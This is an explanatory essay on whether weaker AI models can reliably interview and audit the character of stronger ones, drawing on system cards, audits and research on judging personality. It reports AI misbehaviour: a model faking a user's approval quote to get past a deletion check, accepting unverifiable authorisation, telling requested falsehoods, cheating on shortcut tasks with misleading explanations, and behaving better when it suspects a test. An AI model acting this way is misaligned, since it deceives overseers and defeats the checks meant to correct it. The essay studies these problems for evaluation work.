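# How well can a weaker interviewer assess a stronger AI model's character?

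## What does it mean for a weaker model to assess a stronger one's character?

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic had one of its language models, Claude Opus 4.7, interview a newer and more capable one, Claude Mythos 5.1, about its opinions on its own circumstances. The results appear in the *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's report on the newer model's capabilities, safety and conduct.

A model's character is how it tends to behave, for instance whether it admits mistakes or how it treats a rude user. Interviews are one way to assess it. Developers want to know a model's character before they release it, and they often have other models ask the questions. The model being assessed is the *target*. The *interviewer* is the person or model that asks the questions and chooses the follow-ups. When the target is more capable than the interviewer, it is unclear how far to trust the result. A recruiter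 has a similar problem with a candidate who thinks faster than the recruiter and knows what the recruiter hopes to hear.

The interviewer is often weaker than the target because no better interviewer is available. METR, an outside evaluator, tested Mythos 5.1 before its release and concluded that the model was probably more capable than any then available to the public. The developer of such a model can have it interview a copy of itself, but the copy has the same blind spots, and it may have reason to help the target hide something. The alternative is to use a less capable model. Older and smaller models are usually cheaper to run, which matters when an assessment takes thousands of conversations, and people know them better. Anthropic rated its evidence on the alignment of Mythos 5.1 as somewhat weaker than its evidence on the preceding model, Mythos 5, because its staff had used the newer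 one less.

### Disposition and character

A *disposition* is a stable tendency to act in a certain way in a certain kind of situation. For example, a wine glass is fragile even while it sits safely in the cupboard, because it would break if someone dropped it. For a language model, the situation is the text it receives, and the act is what it writes in reply or, if it has tools for running commands and editing files, what it does with them. A model disposed to admit its errors does so in most of the many conversations where it has made one, even when the wording and the topic change.

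A target's *character* is the set of dispositions that bear on its values, honesty and treatment of others. Anthropic scored Mythos 5.1 on traits including warmth, condescension, support for users' independent decisions, and the loss of good traits over very long conversations.

None of this requires the model to have experiences, just as a glass can be fragile without feeling anything. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) extends the point to richer cases, arguing that even character-level dispositions would not by themselves establish that a system has experiences. Similarly, Anthropic interprets a model's expressed distress or contentment as it would a person's, but makes no strong claim that any experience lies behind the words.

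Character also differs from capability. Capability is what a system can do, and a propensity, in the informal wording of *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), is what it tends to do. The two call for different mathematics, as Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, point out. More ability never hurts on a test, whereas a tendency can do damage in excess as well as in deficiency. Offer a model a choice between a certain $10, an even chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The even chance has the highest expected value, at $15. A reckless model goes for the $500 and a timid one takes the $10, so both get it wrong. Leaving out a scaling factor, the chance of success in their model is the product of two S-shaped curves:

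P(success) ∝ σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the lower and upper limits of what the task tolerates, a sets how steeply success falls off near those limits, and σ is the logistic function, which climbs from 0 to 1. If u is infinite, the tendency can never be too strong, and the formula becomes the standard one for ability. The upper limit makes character harder to rate, because warmth becomes flattery past some point. A scale on which more is always better will therefore rate the wrong targets too highly.

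An interview may also pick up the disposition of a persona rather than that of the underlying model. Developers and users can give a model a persona through the system prompt, a set of instructions that precedes the conversation. In *EigenBench*, Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025) gave each of five models five personas, including a utilitarian, a Taoist and a corporate one, and had the 25 combinations rate one another's answers for kindness. The underlying model accounted for 21% of the variance in the scores and the persona for 79%. Chang and colleagues take the 21% as a sign that models have dispositions that persist across prompts. That seems right, but the 79% should worry an interviewer more. An interview with a model in its default persona is evidence about that persona, and may not tell us much about the same model under another company's instructions.

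### Why a disposition has to be inferred

No single answer shows a disposition. A disposition is a tendency across many situations, most of which will never come up in the interview, and a model that chooses its words partly at random can answer the same question differently when asked again. An inspector cannot look up the tendency in a line of code either, because it comes from billions of numerical weights adjusted in training, and their effect shows most directly in what the model says and does. Asking the target to describe itself does not solve this problem, because the description is also behavior, showing what the target says about itself when asked.

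So the assessor collects many answers and infers the character behind them. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, did this for beliefs, using a method that would also work for character. They treated a belief as a hidden number that any one answer reflects only noisily. In one of their three settings, the models read the medical details of 500 people and answered 16 questions about each, including how likely chronic kidney disease was, whether to order a test, and whether to accept a bet at stated odds. Smolin and Wilder inferred the hidden number from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. The predictions put the withheld answers in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time for highly capable models, but did much worse for less capable ones.

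That is mildly encouraging for a weak interviewer, since it suggests that a strong target's answers are consistent enough to contain a pattern the interviewer could find. But the models in that experiment had no reason to distort their answers about kidney disease, and a target talking about its own honesty might. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also object that the usual "what would you do" questions involve no real situation or consequences, so the answers are weak evidence of what the target does when something is at stake.

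### Eliciting and judging

Assessing a model by interview requires drawing out evidence and then deciding what it shows. The *judge* is the person or model that rates the transcript, and may or may not be the interviewer.

Suppose an interviewer asks a target model what it would do if it found a mistake in a report it had already handed over, and the target says it would tell the user at once. If the interviewer then moves on to the next topic, it has failed to elicit evidence of the target's character. An honest model and a dishonest one would both give that answer, so even an excellent judge couldn't tell from the exchange whether the target is honest.

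Now suppose the interviewer adds that the user has sent the report to a client, a contract depends on it, and nobody else is likely to spot the mistake. The target answers that raising the matter now would only cause alarm, and that it would quietly correct the figure in the next version. The interviewer has drawn out the evidence it wanted. A judge may still be swayed by the considerate tone and rate the target highly for honesty. In that case the judging has failed, even though the transcript contained everything the judge needed.

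Misjudging an answer is easier to fix than failing to ask a question. A developer can have a better model judge an old transcript again, but the transcript won't contain answers to questions the interviewer never asked.

A weaker interviewer may have particular trouble eliciting the behaviour it needs to assess. Anthropic had a similar problem outside interviewing. Models are trained partly on simulated tasks, and loopholes in those tasks can reward cheating. Anthropic had checked its computer-use tasks with older, less capable models, which missed some loopholes because they did not try the strategies that a newer model, Mythos 5.1, would try. The loopholes came to light during the training of Mythos 5.1, and an audit found that around half of the computer-use environments either encouraged cheating or left room for it. Anthropic reports that it partly remedied the problem by giving weaker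 models much more computing time and purpose-built instructions, which helped them find more of the loopholes that stronger models exploit.

Some assessments use an *investigator model*, an interviewer that can also stage scenarios, simulate tools and rewind the conversation. Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos 5.1 used one, and a separate judge model scored the target's behaviour on several dozen dimensions.

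Scores depend partly on the judge, and Chang and colleagues account for this in their statistical method. They fit two lists of numbers to the ratings. One list, v, describes a target's disposition, and the other, u, describes a judge's "lens", meaning how much weight that judge gives to each aspect of the trait. The odds that a judge prefers one target's answer to another's depend on exp(u·v), which combines lens and disposition. Two judges can therefore read identical answers and rank the targets differently without either making a mistake, because one may see kindness where the other sees fawning.

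### The capability gap

The *capability gap* is how much more capable the target is than the interviewer or judge on a stated measure. The measure has to be stated because it affects the size of the gap and sometimes which model is more capable.

One common measure of a model's capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI computes by combining many benchmarks into a single scale. Only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI put Claude Opus 4.7 at about 156. Its *AI in math*, a running collection of findings, gives 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, which has the same weights as Mythos 5.1 but stricter safeguards. The interviewer and target in the opening example were therefore about 8 points apart. The best score has been rising by 14 points a year, so that gap is about seven months of progress. Both scores have error margins of a few points, so this estimate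 is rough.

Which of two models counts as the weaker interviewer can depend on the subject of the interview, and a single overall score doesn't show this. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 2 points above Fable 5.1 on the general index but 3 points below it on software engineering. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models tend to do better at programming, and worse at mathematics, than their general scores would suggest. METR found similar unevenness within Mythos 5.1, which was outstanding at speeding up the training of a small language model, a task with a clear numerical target, but below expert level at open-ended research and conceptual argument.

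This point is limited, because a model that is better at one thing is usually better at others. Across 15 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between tests from different domains and 0.79 between tests from the same domain. Part of that correlation comes from comparing models released years apart, which differ on nearly everything. Successive releases from one company are much closer together, so a lean of two or three points is a large part of the gap between them.

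*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) offers a reason why the same gap in general capability can matter a lot in one activity and little in another. In its account, skill at a task rises with general capability only over a middle range. Below that range the model cannot do the task at all, and above it extra capability adds nothing. Two models may both be above the range for ordinary conversation while one is still within it for mathematics. The interviewer could then follow everything the target says about loyalty or candour but be unable to check its proofs. Engels also calculated that, at one fixed gap in general capability, a chain of oversight in which each trusted model vets a stronger one would succeed 51.7% of the time in a debate and 9.4% of the time in a war game. None of these measures covers interviewing, and an assessment of character should ideally state the capability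 gap for interviewing itself.

### Reliability, kappa and validity

A *structured interview* has fixed questions, fixed rules for follow-ups, and anchored rating scales, which describe what each score means. For honesty about one's own errors, a 1 might mean that the target conceals the error, a 3 that it admits the error when asked, and a 5 that it volunteers the error to its own disadvantage. The opposite extreme is a free conversation followed by an overall impression. Many interviews fall in between, with set opening questions and improvised follow-ups.

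*Reliability* is how far repeated or independent assessments agree with one another. The obvious way to measure it is to count how often two raters agree, but for a rare trait the count flatters them. *Kappa* corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters read the same 100 transcripts for signs of deceit. Each finds it in 10% of them, and they agree on 90% of the transcripts. If both had marked transcripts at random at that rate, they would have agreed on a "yes" in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases and on a "no" in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so chance agreement is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. It is this low because the raters agree on 85 clean transcripts but only 5 deceitful ones, so each rejects half of the transcripts the other marked as deceitful.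 Had each found deceit in half of the transcripts, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80. The faults that matter most in an AI model are often rare, and for rare faults a high percentage of agreement is little evidence that the raters identify the same cases.

*Validity* is how closely an assessment matches what it is meant to measure, such as the target's later conduct. An assessment can be reliable without being valid, and Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) found an example in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. They gave 56 language models a standard personality questionnaire, which mixes statements such as "I worry about things" with opposites such as "I keep my cool". Anxious people agree with the first kind and reject the second, so average scores on the two kinds had a strong negative correlation (−0.82) among 20,993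 human respondents. Among the models the correlation was positive (+0.68), so models that agreed more strongly that they worried also tended to agree more strongly that they kept their cool.

Most of what looked like personality was a habit of answering towards one end of the scale. This habit accounted for 81 to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9 to 16% between people. Five models gave the same number for every statement, so their answers were perfectly consistent but gave no information about their anxiety. The habit was weaker in the more capable commercial models, but still present. An interviewer who can ask follow-up questions has a better chance than a questionnaire of detecting a target that agrees with everything, provided the interviewer thinks to ask the opposite question.

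## What happens today when one AI model interviews another?

Anthropic has its models question one another in two main ways. In *automated interviews*, an older model asks a new model about the new model's situation. In the *automated behavioural audit*, an investigator model puts the new model through simulated scenarios to see what it does. The new model has been the stronger one in both, though by very different margins.

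### Automated interviews

The interviews are part of Anthropic's work on model welfare, which studies whether a model has interests that matter morally and, if so, how it is faring. In April 2026 Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 interview Claude Mythos Preview about fewer than 20 aspects of Mythos Preview's situation, with about 50 interviews on each. Mythos Preview was clearly the stronger model. Opus 4.6 had been Anthropic's best model until then, and Anthropic described Mythos Preview's programming and reasoning abilities as substantially beyond those of any model it had trained before.

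By September 2026, when Opus 4.7 interviewed Mythos 5.1, the list had grown to 41 seed questions. Opus 4.7 conducted about 25 interviews on each, roughly 1,000 in total. The target, Mythos 5.1, was again the stronger model, by the eight or so index points calculated earlier.

Each interview starts from a seed question about one aspect of the target's situation, such as its eventual retirement or its lack of a say in how Anthropic trains its successors. The interviewer reads the answer and decides what to ask next. Anthropic varies the interviewer's style, persona and follow-ups between interviews so that the result doesn't depend on one way of asking. The target rates its feelings about that aspect of its situation from negative to positive, and Anthropic averages the ratings and compares them with those of other models.

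Only the opening of the interview is fixed, so a weak interviewer could fall short in its follow-ups. According to *Model Welfare*, an online summary of the April results, Mythos Preview regarded retirement as acceptable if Anthropic archived its weights rather than deleting them. A good interviewer would then ask what the model would do if it learned that Anthropic was about to delete them.

*An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, an online summary, reports that 43.2% of Mythos Preview's ratings were mildly negative, 20.9% neutral and 33.8% mildly positive. Across seven Claude models, retirement and the lack of input on successors drew the lowest ratings. *Section 5* of the same summary reports that Mythos Preview expressed high uncertainty in every interview about whether it matters morally, and warned in 83% of them that training might have made its self-reports unreliable.

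Mythos 5.1 took a mildly positive view of its circumstances, and Anthropic found its ratings in line with those of other recent models. Its most frequent concern was again whether its own answers were valid. It often pointed out that it might be answering positively only because it had been trained to, and it most consistently refused consent to training that shapes such reports.

### What the ratings can show

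If one model rates its situation higher than its predecessor did, it may view that situation more favorably, or its training may have changed how it talks about itself. The rating alone doesn't show which. Comparing April's figures with September's is even riskier, because Anthropic had changed both the interviewer and the questions. It is safer to compare models that had the same interviewer and questions.

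Anthropic also scores how consistent a target's answers are across repeated interviews. Mythos Preview scored roughly 7 to 8, the highest of seven generations of Claude models, and Anthropic later rated Opus 5, released in July 2026, among the most consistent it had evaluated. The score measures reliability, and a low score is a stronger reason for doubt than a high score is for trust. If a target appears content in one interview and miserable in the next, neither answer tells us much about a stable disposition. But consistent answers could reflect either a settled view or a learned response.

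A more demanding test uses leading interviewers. Anthropic tells some interviewers to steer the target towards a positive answer and others towards a negative one, then measures the gap between the resulting ratings. The gap would be wide if the target simply agreed with whoever was asking, and almost zero if it had a firm view. For Mythos 5.1, it was 0.69 points on a 7-point scale.

That is about a ninth of the scale's six-point range, so the interviewers could not move the model from contentment to distress. But the ratings cluster in the middle of the scale. If neutral and mildly positive are one point apart, as the labels suggest, the gap is more than two-thirds of that distance. A different interviewer could therefore change an overall finding of "mildly positive" to something close to neutral, and small differences between models deserve little weight unless the interviewers were equally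 neutral.

A small gap also has two possible causes. The target may have a firm view, or the interviewer may be bad at leading. A much less capable interviewer may push so clumsily that the target notices the pressure and discounts it. Newer targets have tended to look steadier, and Mythos Preview was the least easily led of the seven generations. Some of that steadiness could be real firmness, and some could come from targets becoming more capable relative to their interviewers. Anthropic could find out by running the test with interviewers of several strengths. If the gap stayed near 0.69 as the interviewers improved, the target's firmness would be the better explanation.

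Even a target that nobody can lead may be wrong about itself, or lying. A practised liar also sticks to the story.

### Interviews with internal documents

Anthropic's researchers also interview models by hand, in what the company calls high-context interviews. A researcher gives the target internal documents about its own training and testing before or while asking for its views. In an automated interview, the target answers questions about circumstances it may know little about. A target that has read the documents can respond to what happened to it, and a researcher who knows the documents can check its claims against them. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also had outsiders assess the model, including the research organisation Eleos AI and a clinical psychiatrist.

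The documents a model is given can also influence its answers, as leading questions do. When Anthropic gave Opus 5 the draft of its system card and extensive internal documentation, the model lowered an estimate of its own moral status to between 15% and 35%. Mowshowitz, in the review *Claude Opus 5*, called this stacking the deck, since the model may have anchored on what Anthropic had written about an earlier model. The drop could also be a reasonable response to new information. To distinguish between these explanations, a researcher would have to give the same model different selections of documents, much as the automated test uses interviewers who lead in different directions. This would take many more sessions than one researcher could easily conduct by hand.

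### A conversation between equals

In another Anthropic test, two copies of the same model talk to each other with no task, so there is no capability gap. In 2025 these conversations often drifted into spiritual themes, a pattern the company called the "spiritual bliss" attractor. Anthropic has repeated the test on models from Opus 4 to Fable 5.1, and the behaviour seemed to vanish in later models.

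Korpman (2026), in *Did Claude Lose Religion, or Did Anthropic's Tests Miss It?*, had a single copy of the model talk alone instead of with another copy. Opus 4.5 showed the behaviour in 98% of these monologues but only 5% of two-copy conversations, so the tendency was still there even though the two-copy test rarely elicited it. Newer models rarely showed it in monologues (12.5% for Opus 4.7 and 3.5% for Opus 4.8), but other prompts, such as a menu of topics to choose from, could still bring it back.

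The interviewer failed to elicit the disposition even though it was exactly as capable as the target. A low score from one format is therefore weak evidence that a disposition is absent, however capable the interviewer. A developer that switches to a stronger interviewer but keeps the same format may still miss the disposition.

### The behavioural audit

The audit covers far more of a target's character than the welfare interviews do. It starts with a list of about 2,100 scenario descriptions, most of them handwritten. Some describe attempts at misuse, some give the target a chance to misbehave on its own initiative, and others involve routine work or open-ended exploration meant to turn up surprises. An investigator model receives one description and builds a situation around it.

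Suppose the question in the description is whether the target accepts claims of authority that it can't check. The investigator writes a system prompt that makes the target an assistant at a small company, gives it a simulated tool for deleting customer records, and then plays an employee who wants the records deleted. The target asks whether a manager has agreed. The investigator rewinds to just before the request and has the employee mention that the manager approved it by phone. This time the target deletes the records. Afterwards, a separate judge model reads the transcript and scores the target on several dozen dimensions, including acceptance of authorisation it can't verify.

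Rewinding helps a weaker investigator because the investigator has a record of every failed attempt, while the target retains nothing from them. One session can contain dozens of these conversations. The investigator can also insert earlier turns that the target never wrote and see whether the target continues in the same way. It can consult a reference library on AI safety, recent news and how Anthropic's staff use Claude. In many sessions the target works with real tools on an isolated computer, so the investigator doesn't have to invent every result. Some of these sessions start from copies of Anthropic's own code or records of real internal work.

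Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions for Mythos 5.1. The April audit of Mythos Preview had about 2,300, according to *Overview*, in the same online summary of that card. The investigators for Mythos 5.1 were Mythos 5 and a "helpful-only" variant of it, trained without safeguards. The variant is useful because an ordinary model may be unwilling to play a fraudster or a would-be bomb-maker convincingly. Mythos 5 was also the judge. Mythos 5.1 was stronger than both and beat Mythos 5 on most capability tests, but it was the next version of the same model, and the gap was much smaller than in the welfare interviews.

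The judge scores every transcript on every dimension, whether or not it is relevant. It checks a conversation about personal finance for sexual content and political propaganda, which will almost never be there, so the average scores depend heavily on the mix of scenarios. A score of 2 out of 10 on a fault doesn't mean that the target shows it in a fifth of its conversations, so Anthropic uses the scores mainly to compare models. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse than Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5 on overall misaligned behaviour. It accepted unverifiable authorisation more readily than Opus 5 did, but was less likely to ignore a user's explicit constraints.

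Such comparisons assume that the judge treats all targets alike. If Anthropic used the same set-up for every model, Mythos 5 investigated and judged itself, so it is reasonable to worry about favouritism. In a separate test, Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. It was the first model to do so since Opus 4.7, which suggests that Mythos 5, the judge in this audit, does not have this particular bias. The bias would be a concern if Anthropic makes Mythos 5.1 the judge of its successor.

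Broad averages can also hide a specific weakness. In the audit, Mythos 5.1 seemed somewhat more honest than earlier models, with fewer false claims to have finished a task. But elsewhere in the same assessment, Anthropic found it less honest under pressure, because it more often followed a system prompt that asked it to say something it knew was false, if it thought the falsehood would do little harm. Both findings can be true, since a person who admits mistakes may still tell small lies when an employer tells them to. A single honesty rating would blur the two.

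### The audit's blind spots

Anthropic lists seven blind spots in this audit. Five are gaps in what the scenarios cover:

- The audit has few very long conversations, although a target may need many turns before anyone can talk it into misbehaving.
- It only approximates work among several AI agents, because the investigator plays all the others.
- Most sessions are in English, so misbehaviour that comes more easily in other languages counts for too little.
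- It uses *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, mostly to see whether users could then misuse the model, and doesn't look for subtler changes in the model's conduct afterwards.
- It has too few impossible tasks, which sometimes lead models to look for holes in the *sandbox*, the sealed-off computer they work in.

More scenarios and more computing time would narrow most of these gaps. The gap involving several agents may be harder to close with a weaker investigator. When a strong model works with copies of itself, the other agents are equally capable, and an investigator from an earlier generation may not be able to play them.

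Rare behaviour is also hard to assess, and running more sessions helps only slowly. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to much of its internal discussion and asked it to review a draft of the alignment assessment. The model said the draft was largely accurate but that its list of blind spots omitted some known gaps, such as limited coverage of certain rare but serious behaviours. Anthropic replied that no feasible number of investigations could characterise such behaviours well, which it called an inherent limit of behavioural testing.

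A short calculation supports Anthropic's reply. If a target misbehaves with probability p in each session, the chance that n independent sessions catch it at least once is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1 in 10,000 and n at 4,100, this comes to about 34%. At 1 in 100,000 it is 4%. Rates this low are realistic. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of the model, it found the model working around restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 outputs. In one case, a check required the user's approval for a deletion, and the model supplied a quotation that the user had never written. An investigator improves these odds by steering towards misbehaviour, but only towards kinds that it or the scenario's author has thought of.

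The remaining two blind spots concern realism. Simulated scenarios don't unfold the way real work does, and flaws in a sandbox can reveal to the target that it is in a test. Anthropic starts only a few sessions from records of real work, because using too many would limit the audit to a few situations, and a record containing an older model's responses looks unnatural to a new model. Simulating a convincing environment for a more perceptive target is probably the hardest part of the audit for a weaker investigator.

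Models are getting better at spotting tests. In November 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, and its assessment again included automated interviews and a behavioural audit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found few surprises in the welfare section. For the audit, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed the transcripts, and a judge scored how far the model had treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more out of 10 meant this awareness was linked to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored that high in 43% of transcripts, against 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

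cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that these percentages leave out what a reader most needs, namely whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, and by how much. The objection is fair. A model that suspects a test and behaves as it would anyway does the audit no harm, whereas one that behaves better because of the suspicion will get a higher rating than it deserves.

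A small outside experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task with a tempting shortcut and added one line at the top, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, took the shortcut in 7% of runs, compared with 34% without it. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it tentative. Still, if the pattern holds more widely, an audit that Fable 5.2 recognises as an audit will understate how often the model cheats, while the same audit would have been roughly right about Fable 5.1.

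### Petri, and tests outside Anthropic

Anyone can run a similar audit with Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. The user writes seed instructions in ordinary language, for instance to find out whether the target will hide a mistake from its employer. An "auditor" model plans an approach, writes the system prompt, sends messages as the user, makes up tools and their results, and rolls the conversation back when a line of questioning fails. A judge model then scores the transcript on a list of dimensions, which the user can change. Petri 2.0 added ways to keep scenarios realistic. Outside users don't have Anthropic's internal code and work records to build scenarios from, but the work is divided the same way.

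Petri's users choose which models act as auditor, target and judge. A researcher can keep the target and scenarios fixed, swap in a weaker auditor, and see what it misses. Varying the judge separately would show whether eliciting or judging suffers more as the capability gap grows. Comparing auditors doesn't reveal faults that they all miss, so the researcher also needs targets whose faults are known in advance, such as the models in AuditBench, which have planted hidden behaviours.

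In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI also tested each other's released models, and Anthropic used its automated auditor on OpenAI's. Anthropic again made comparisons with other developers' models, using Petri, in its assessment of Mythos Preview. But most published results still come from developers' reports on their own models. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared several of Anthropic's cards with others from OpenAI and Google to assess how transparent and verifiable they were. Such a review can find gaps in the documentation, but someone else has to test the model.

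An outsider who tests a model may find its behavior as hard to judge as to elicit. On a benchmark of tempting shortcuts that peralice was helping to build, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. The automated grader correctly marked some of the Fable runs as cheating, but when peralice skimmed them, the model's explanations were so plausible that the grader seemed wrong. A closer look showed that the numbers in the model's descriptions of its solutions differed slightly from those in its code, and the difference changed what the code did.

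## Do more intelligent people judge character better?

Since the 1920s, psychologists have tested whether more intelligent people are better judges of character. They are, but only slightly, and it often matters more whom they are judging and what they get to see. On its own, the case of Fable 5.2 seems to favour choosing the most intelligent judge available, because the evidence that it had cheated was in the transcript and a sharper reader might have spotted it immediately.

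### The Realistic Accuracy Model

The psychologist David Funder proposed the *Realistic Accuracy Model* in 1995 to explain how people judge personality correctly. The model has four steps, and a judgment is accurate only if all of them succeed. His textbook chapter *The Accuracy of Personality Judgment* (W. W. Norton) uses the example of someone who runs into a burning house and rescues the family inside. The rescue is *relevant* because it reveals courage. It is *available* to you only if you are there to see it. You then have to *detect* it, which you won't if you are looking the other way, and *use* it correctly by concluding that the rescuer is brave.

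One way to express this is as a product. With numbers invented for illustration, suppose each step succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others:

P(accurate judgment) = relevance × availability × detection × use = 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

An interviewer who notices half as many cues has a detection rate of 0.4, and the chance of an accurate judgment falls to 0.20. If a more skilled person writes this interviewer a script whose questions always produce a relevant answer in plain view, relevance and availability rise to 1.0. The chance then recovers to 0.32 (1.0 × 1.0 × 0.4 × 0.8), which makes up more than half of the loss from poor detection.

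The same script would raise the better interviewer from 0.41 to 0.64. A developer could also reach 0.64 by having the weak interviewer follow the script and giving the transcript to the better judge, since only detection and use remain after the interview.

Relevance and availability are mostly part of eliciting cues, while detection and use are mostly part of judging them. Eliciting also depends on detection, because an interviewer who doesn't notice an evasive answer won't ask the follow-up that would have produced the next cue. *The profile of the 'Good Judge' in HRM* (De Kock, Lievens and Born, 2018), a review of research on hiring and staff appraisal, proposes adding elicitation to the four-step model as a separate step.

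In practice, a script won't raise relevance to 1.0, and a rigid one may lower it. Extraverts and introverts behave very differently at a party but much the same on a bus, where almost everybody sits quietly. The W. W. Norton chapter suggests this is why, in some research, free-ranging job interviews revealed personality better than tightly scripted ones. Psychiatry, where lay interviewers have long worked from scripts, offers a larger test.

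Interviewers can also suppress the evidence they need. Employees hide their mistakes from a boss who loses their temper over bad news, so that boss knows less about them than an equally intelligent boss who stays calm.

### The search for the good judge

Taft reviewed the early research in 1955 and found no clear picture of what makes someone a good judge of character. People who judged well in one setting, or on one trait, often did no better than others in different settings or on different traits. Little research followed for about 30 years.

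The pessimism was probably premature, because the early studies used poor statistical methods. Accuracy is hard to measure partly because most people are honest and friendly, so a judge can score well by describing everyone that way. Psychologists now separate this *normative* accuracy, knowing what people are generally like, from *distinctive* accuracy, telling one person from another. An AI developer looking for the one model that deceives its users needs distinctive accuracy.

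De Kock and colleagues found 54 studies of what makes an accurate judge, published between 1927 and 2017. Across 14 samples with 1,645 judges, the average correlation between cognitive ability and accuracy was 0.18, so cognitive ability accounted for about 3% of the variation in accuracy. If the judges were split into halves by cognitive ability, about 59% of the higher half would be more accurate than the median judge, against 41% of the lower half. The judge's personality was almost unrelated to accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.04.

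The individual results vary widely. An early study of 400 people found an average correlation of 0.54, whereas Letzring (2008), with 138 people, found essentially none. Smither and Reilly (1987) had 90 people rate videotapes of five performers at work. The moderately intelligent raters were more accurate than both the least and the most intelligent. De Kock and colleagues suggest that judging may require a certain minimum of ability, above which more adds little. If so, a weaker interviewer would need to reach that minimum but not match the target's ability. However, Smither and Reilly's study is too small to support this conclusion firmly.

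Knowledge of how traits show in behaviour, which Christiansen and colleagues (2005) called *dispositional intelligence*, predicts accuracy better than general intelligence does. Their test of it has 45 items. In one, test-takers choose what else is likely to be true of coworkers who tend to be sceptical and cynical. The right answer is that they are condescending, not that they get upset easily. In another, test-takers choose the situation most relevant to empathy, and the right answer is bumping into the athlete who has just lost the team a game.

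Christiansen and colleagues had 122 students watch videos of people answering job-interview questions and rate their personalities. The students also rated people they knew, who later described themselves on a questionnaire. General mental ability correlated 0.25 with accuracy, and dispositional intelligence between 0.41 and 0.52, depending on the measure of accuracy. Later studies found weaker correlations for dispositional intelligence, some as low as 0.22. The review's average for it, over eight samples and 1,144 judges, is 0.31, still well above the figure for general ability.

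Dispositional intelligence, the understanding of how traits, behaviour and situations relate, is distinct from general intelligence. In *An in-depth look at dispositional reasoning and interviewer accuracy* (2015), De Kock, Lievens and Born tested 146 managers who watched videotaped interviews. Dispositional intelligence predicted how accurately the managers judged the interviewees, even after controlling for cognitive ability. Knowing which traits tend to go together mattered most (0.33), followed by knowing which situations bring out a trait (0.26) and recognising the trait behind a particular behaviour (0.14).

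Most of this research concerns people who watch a video and fill in a form, so it provides little evidence about how to draw out signs of character. Letzring, by contrast, had strangers talk freely in groups of three and then judge one another. The accurate judges were socially skilled. They kept eye contact, seemed interested and talked about the others' accomplishments. People who only watched these conversations also judged more accurately when more of the participants were good judges. The good judges had probably drawn out better evidence, since their own skill at observing couldn't have helped the watchers. An interviewer's manner can therefore help people who weren't present judge more accurately.

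About 81% of the studies in the review measured accuracy by comparing judges' ratings with a benchmark, often experts' ratings. Only about 4% used an outside outcome such as later job performance. The correlation of 0.18 therefore mostly concerns agreement with better-placed raters, and is much weaker evidence about who can predict conduct.

Recent work hasn't made intelligence look more important. *Intelligent people are better judges of the intelligence of others* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on a German experiment where 198 people watched 50 one-minute videos and estimated how intelligent each speaker was. Brighter judges were more accurate, relying on how clearly the speakers articulated and what they said. But the correlations between accuracy and the judges' abilities and moods were all 0.23 or less, according to *The good judge of intelligence*, an online summary. One would also expect a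 clever judge to have the greatest advantage when judging intelligence, since the judge can assess the speaker's reasoning directly. *A large-scale, gamified online assessment of first impressions* (2025) leaves open whether good judging is a single ability and whether training improves it.

### Readable people and visible traits

People differ far more in how easy they are to judge than in how well they judge others. In a study of 380 people, Human and Biesanz (2013) estimated a spread of 0.20 in how easy people were to judge and 0.04 in how well they judged. People who are easy to judge behave consistently, so acquaintances who know them from different settings describe them similarly. They also tend to be well adjusted, and *Target adjustment and self-other agreement* found that well-adjusted people make even their less visible traits easier for a new acquaintance to see.

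Good judges of character may show their skill only with some people. Rogers and Biesanz (2019), in *Reassessing the good judge of personality*, tested this in four large samples. The participants they expected to be good judges did form more accurate impressions, but mainly of people who were easy to read.

Funder's model predicts this. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an open target gives the judge a usable cue 90% of the time and a guarded one 20% of the time. A good judge interprets 80% of these cues correctly and a poor judge 40%. With the open target, the good judge is right 72% of the time and the poor judge 36%. With the guarded target, the figures are 16% and 8%. Replacing the poor judge with the good one therefore improves accuracy on the guarded target by only 8 percentage points. Keeping the poor judge but finding a situation in which the guarded target gives cues as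 often as the open one would improve it by 28 points.

Visibility matters for traits as well. *An Other Perspective on Personality* (Connelly and Ones, 2010) combined 263 samples covering more than 44,000 people, each rated by one or more observers. The table shows the average correlation between one observer's rating of a person and that person's self-rating.

| Trait | Strangers | Work colleagues | Friends | Family |
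|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
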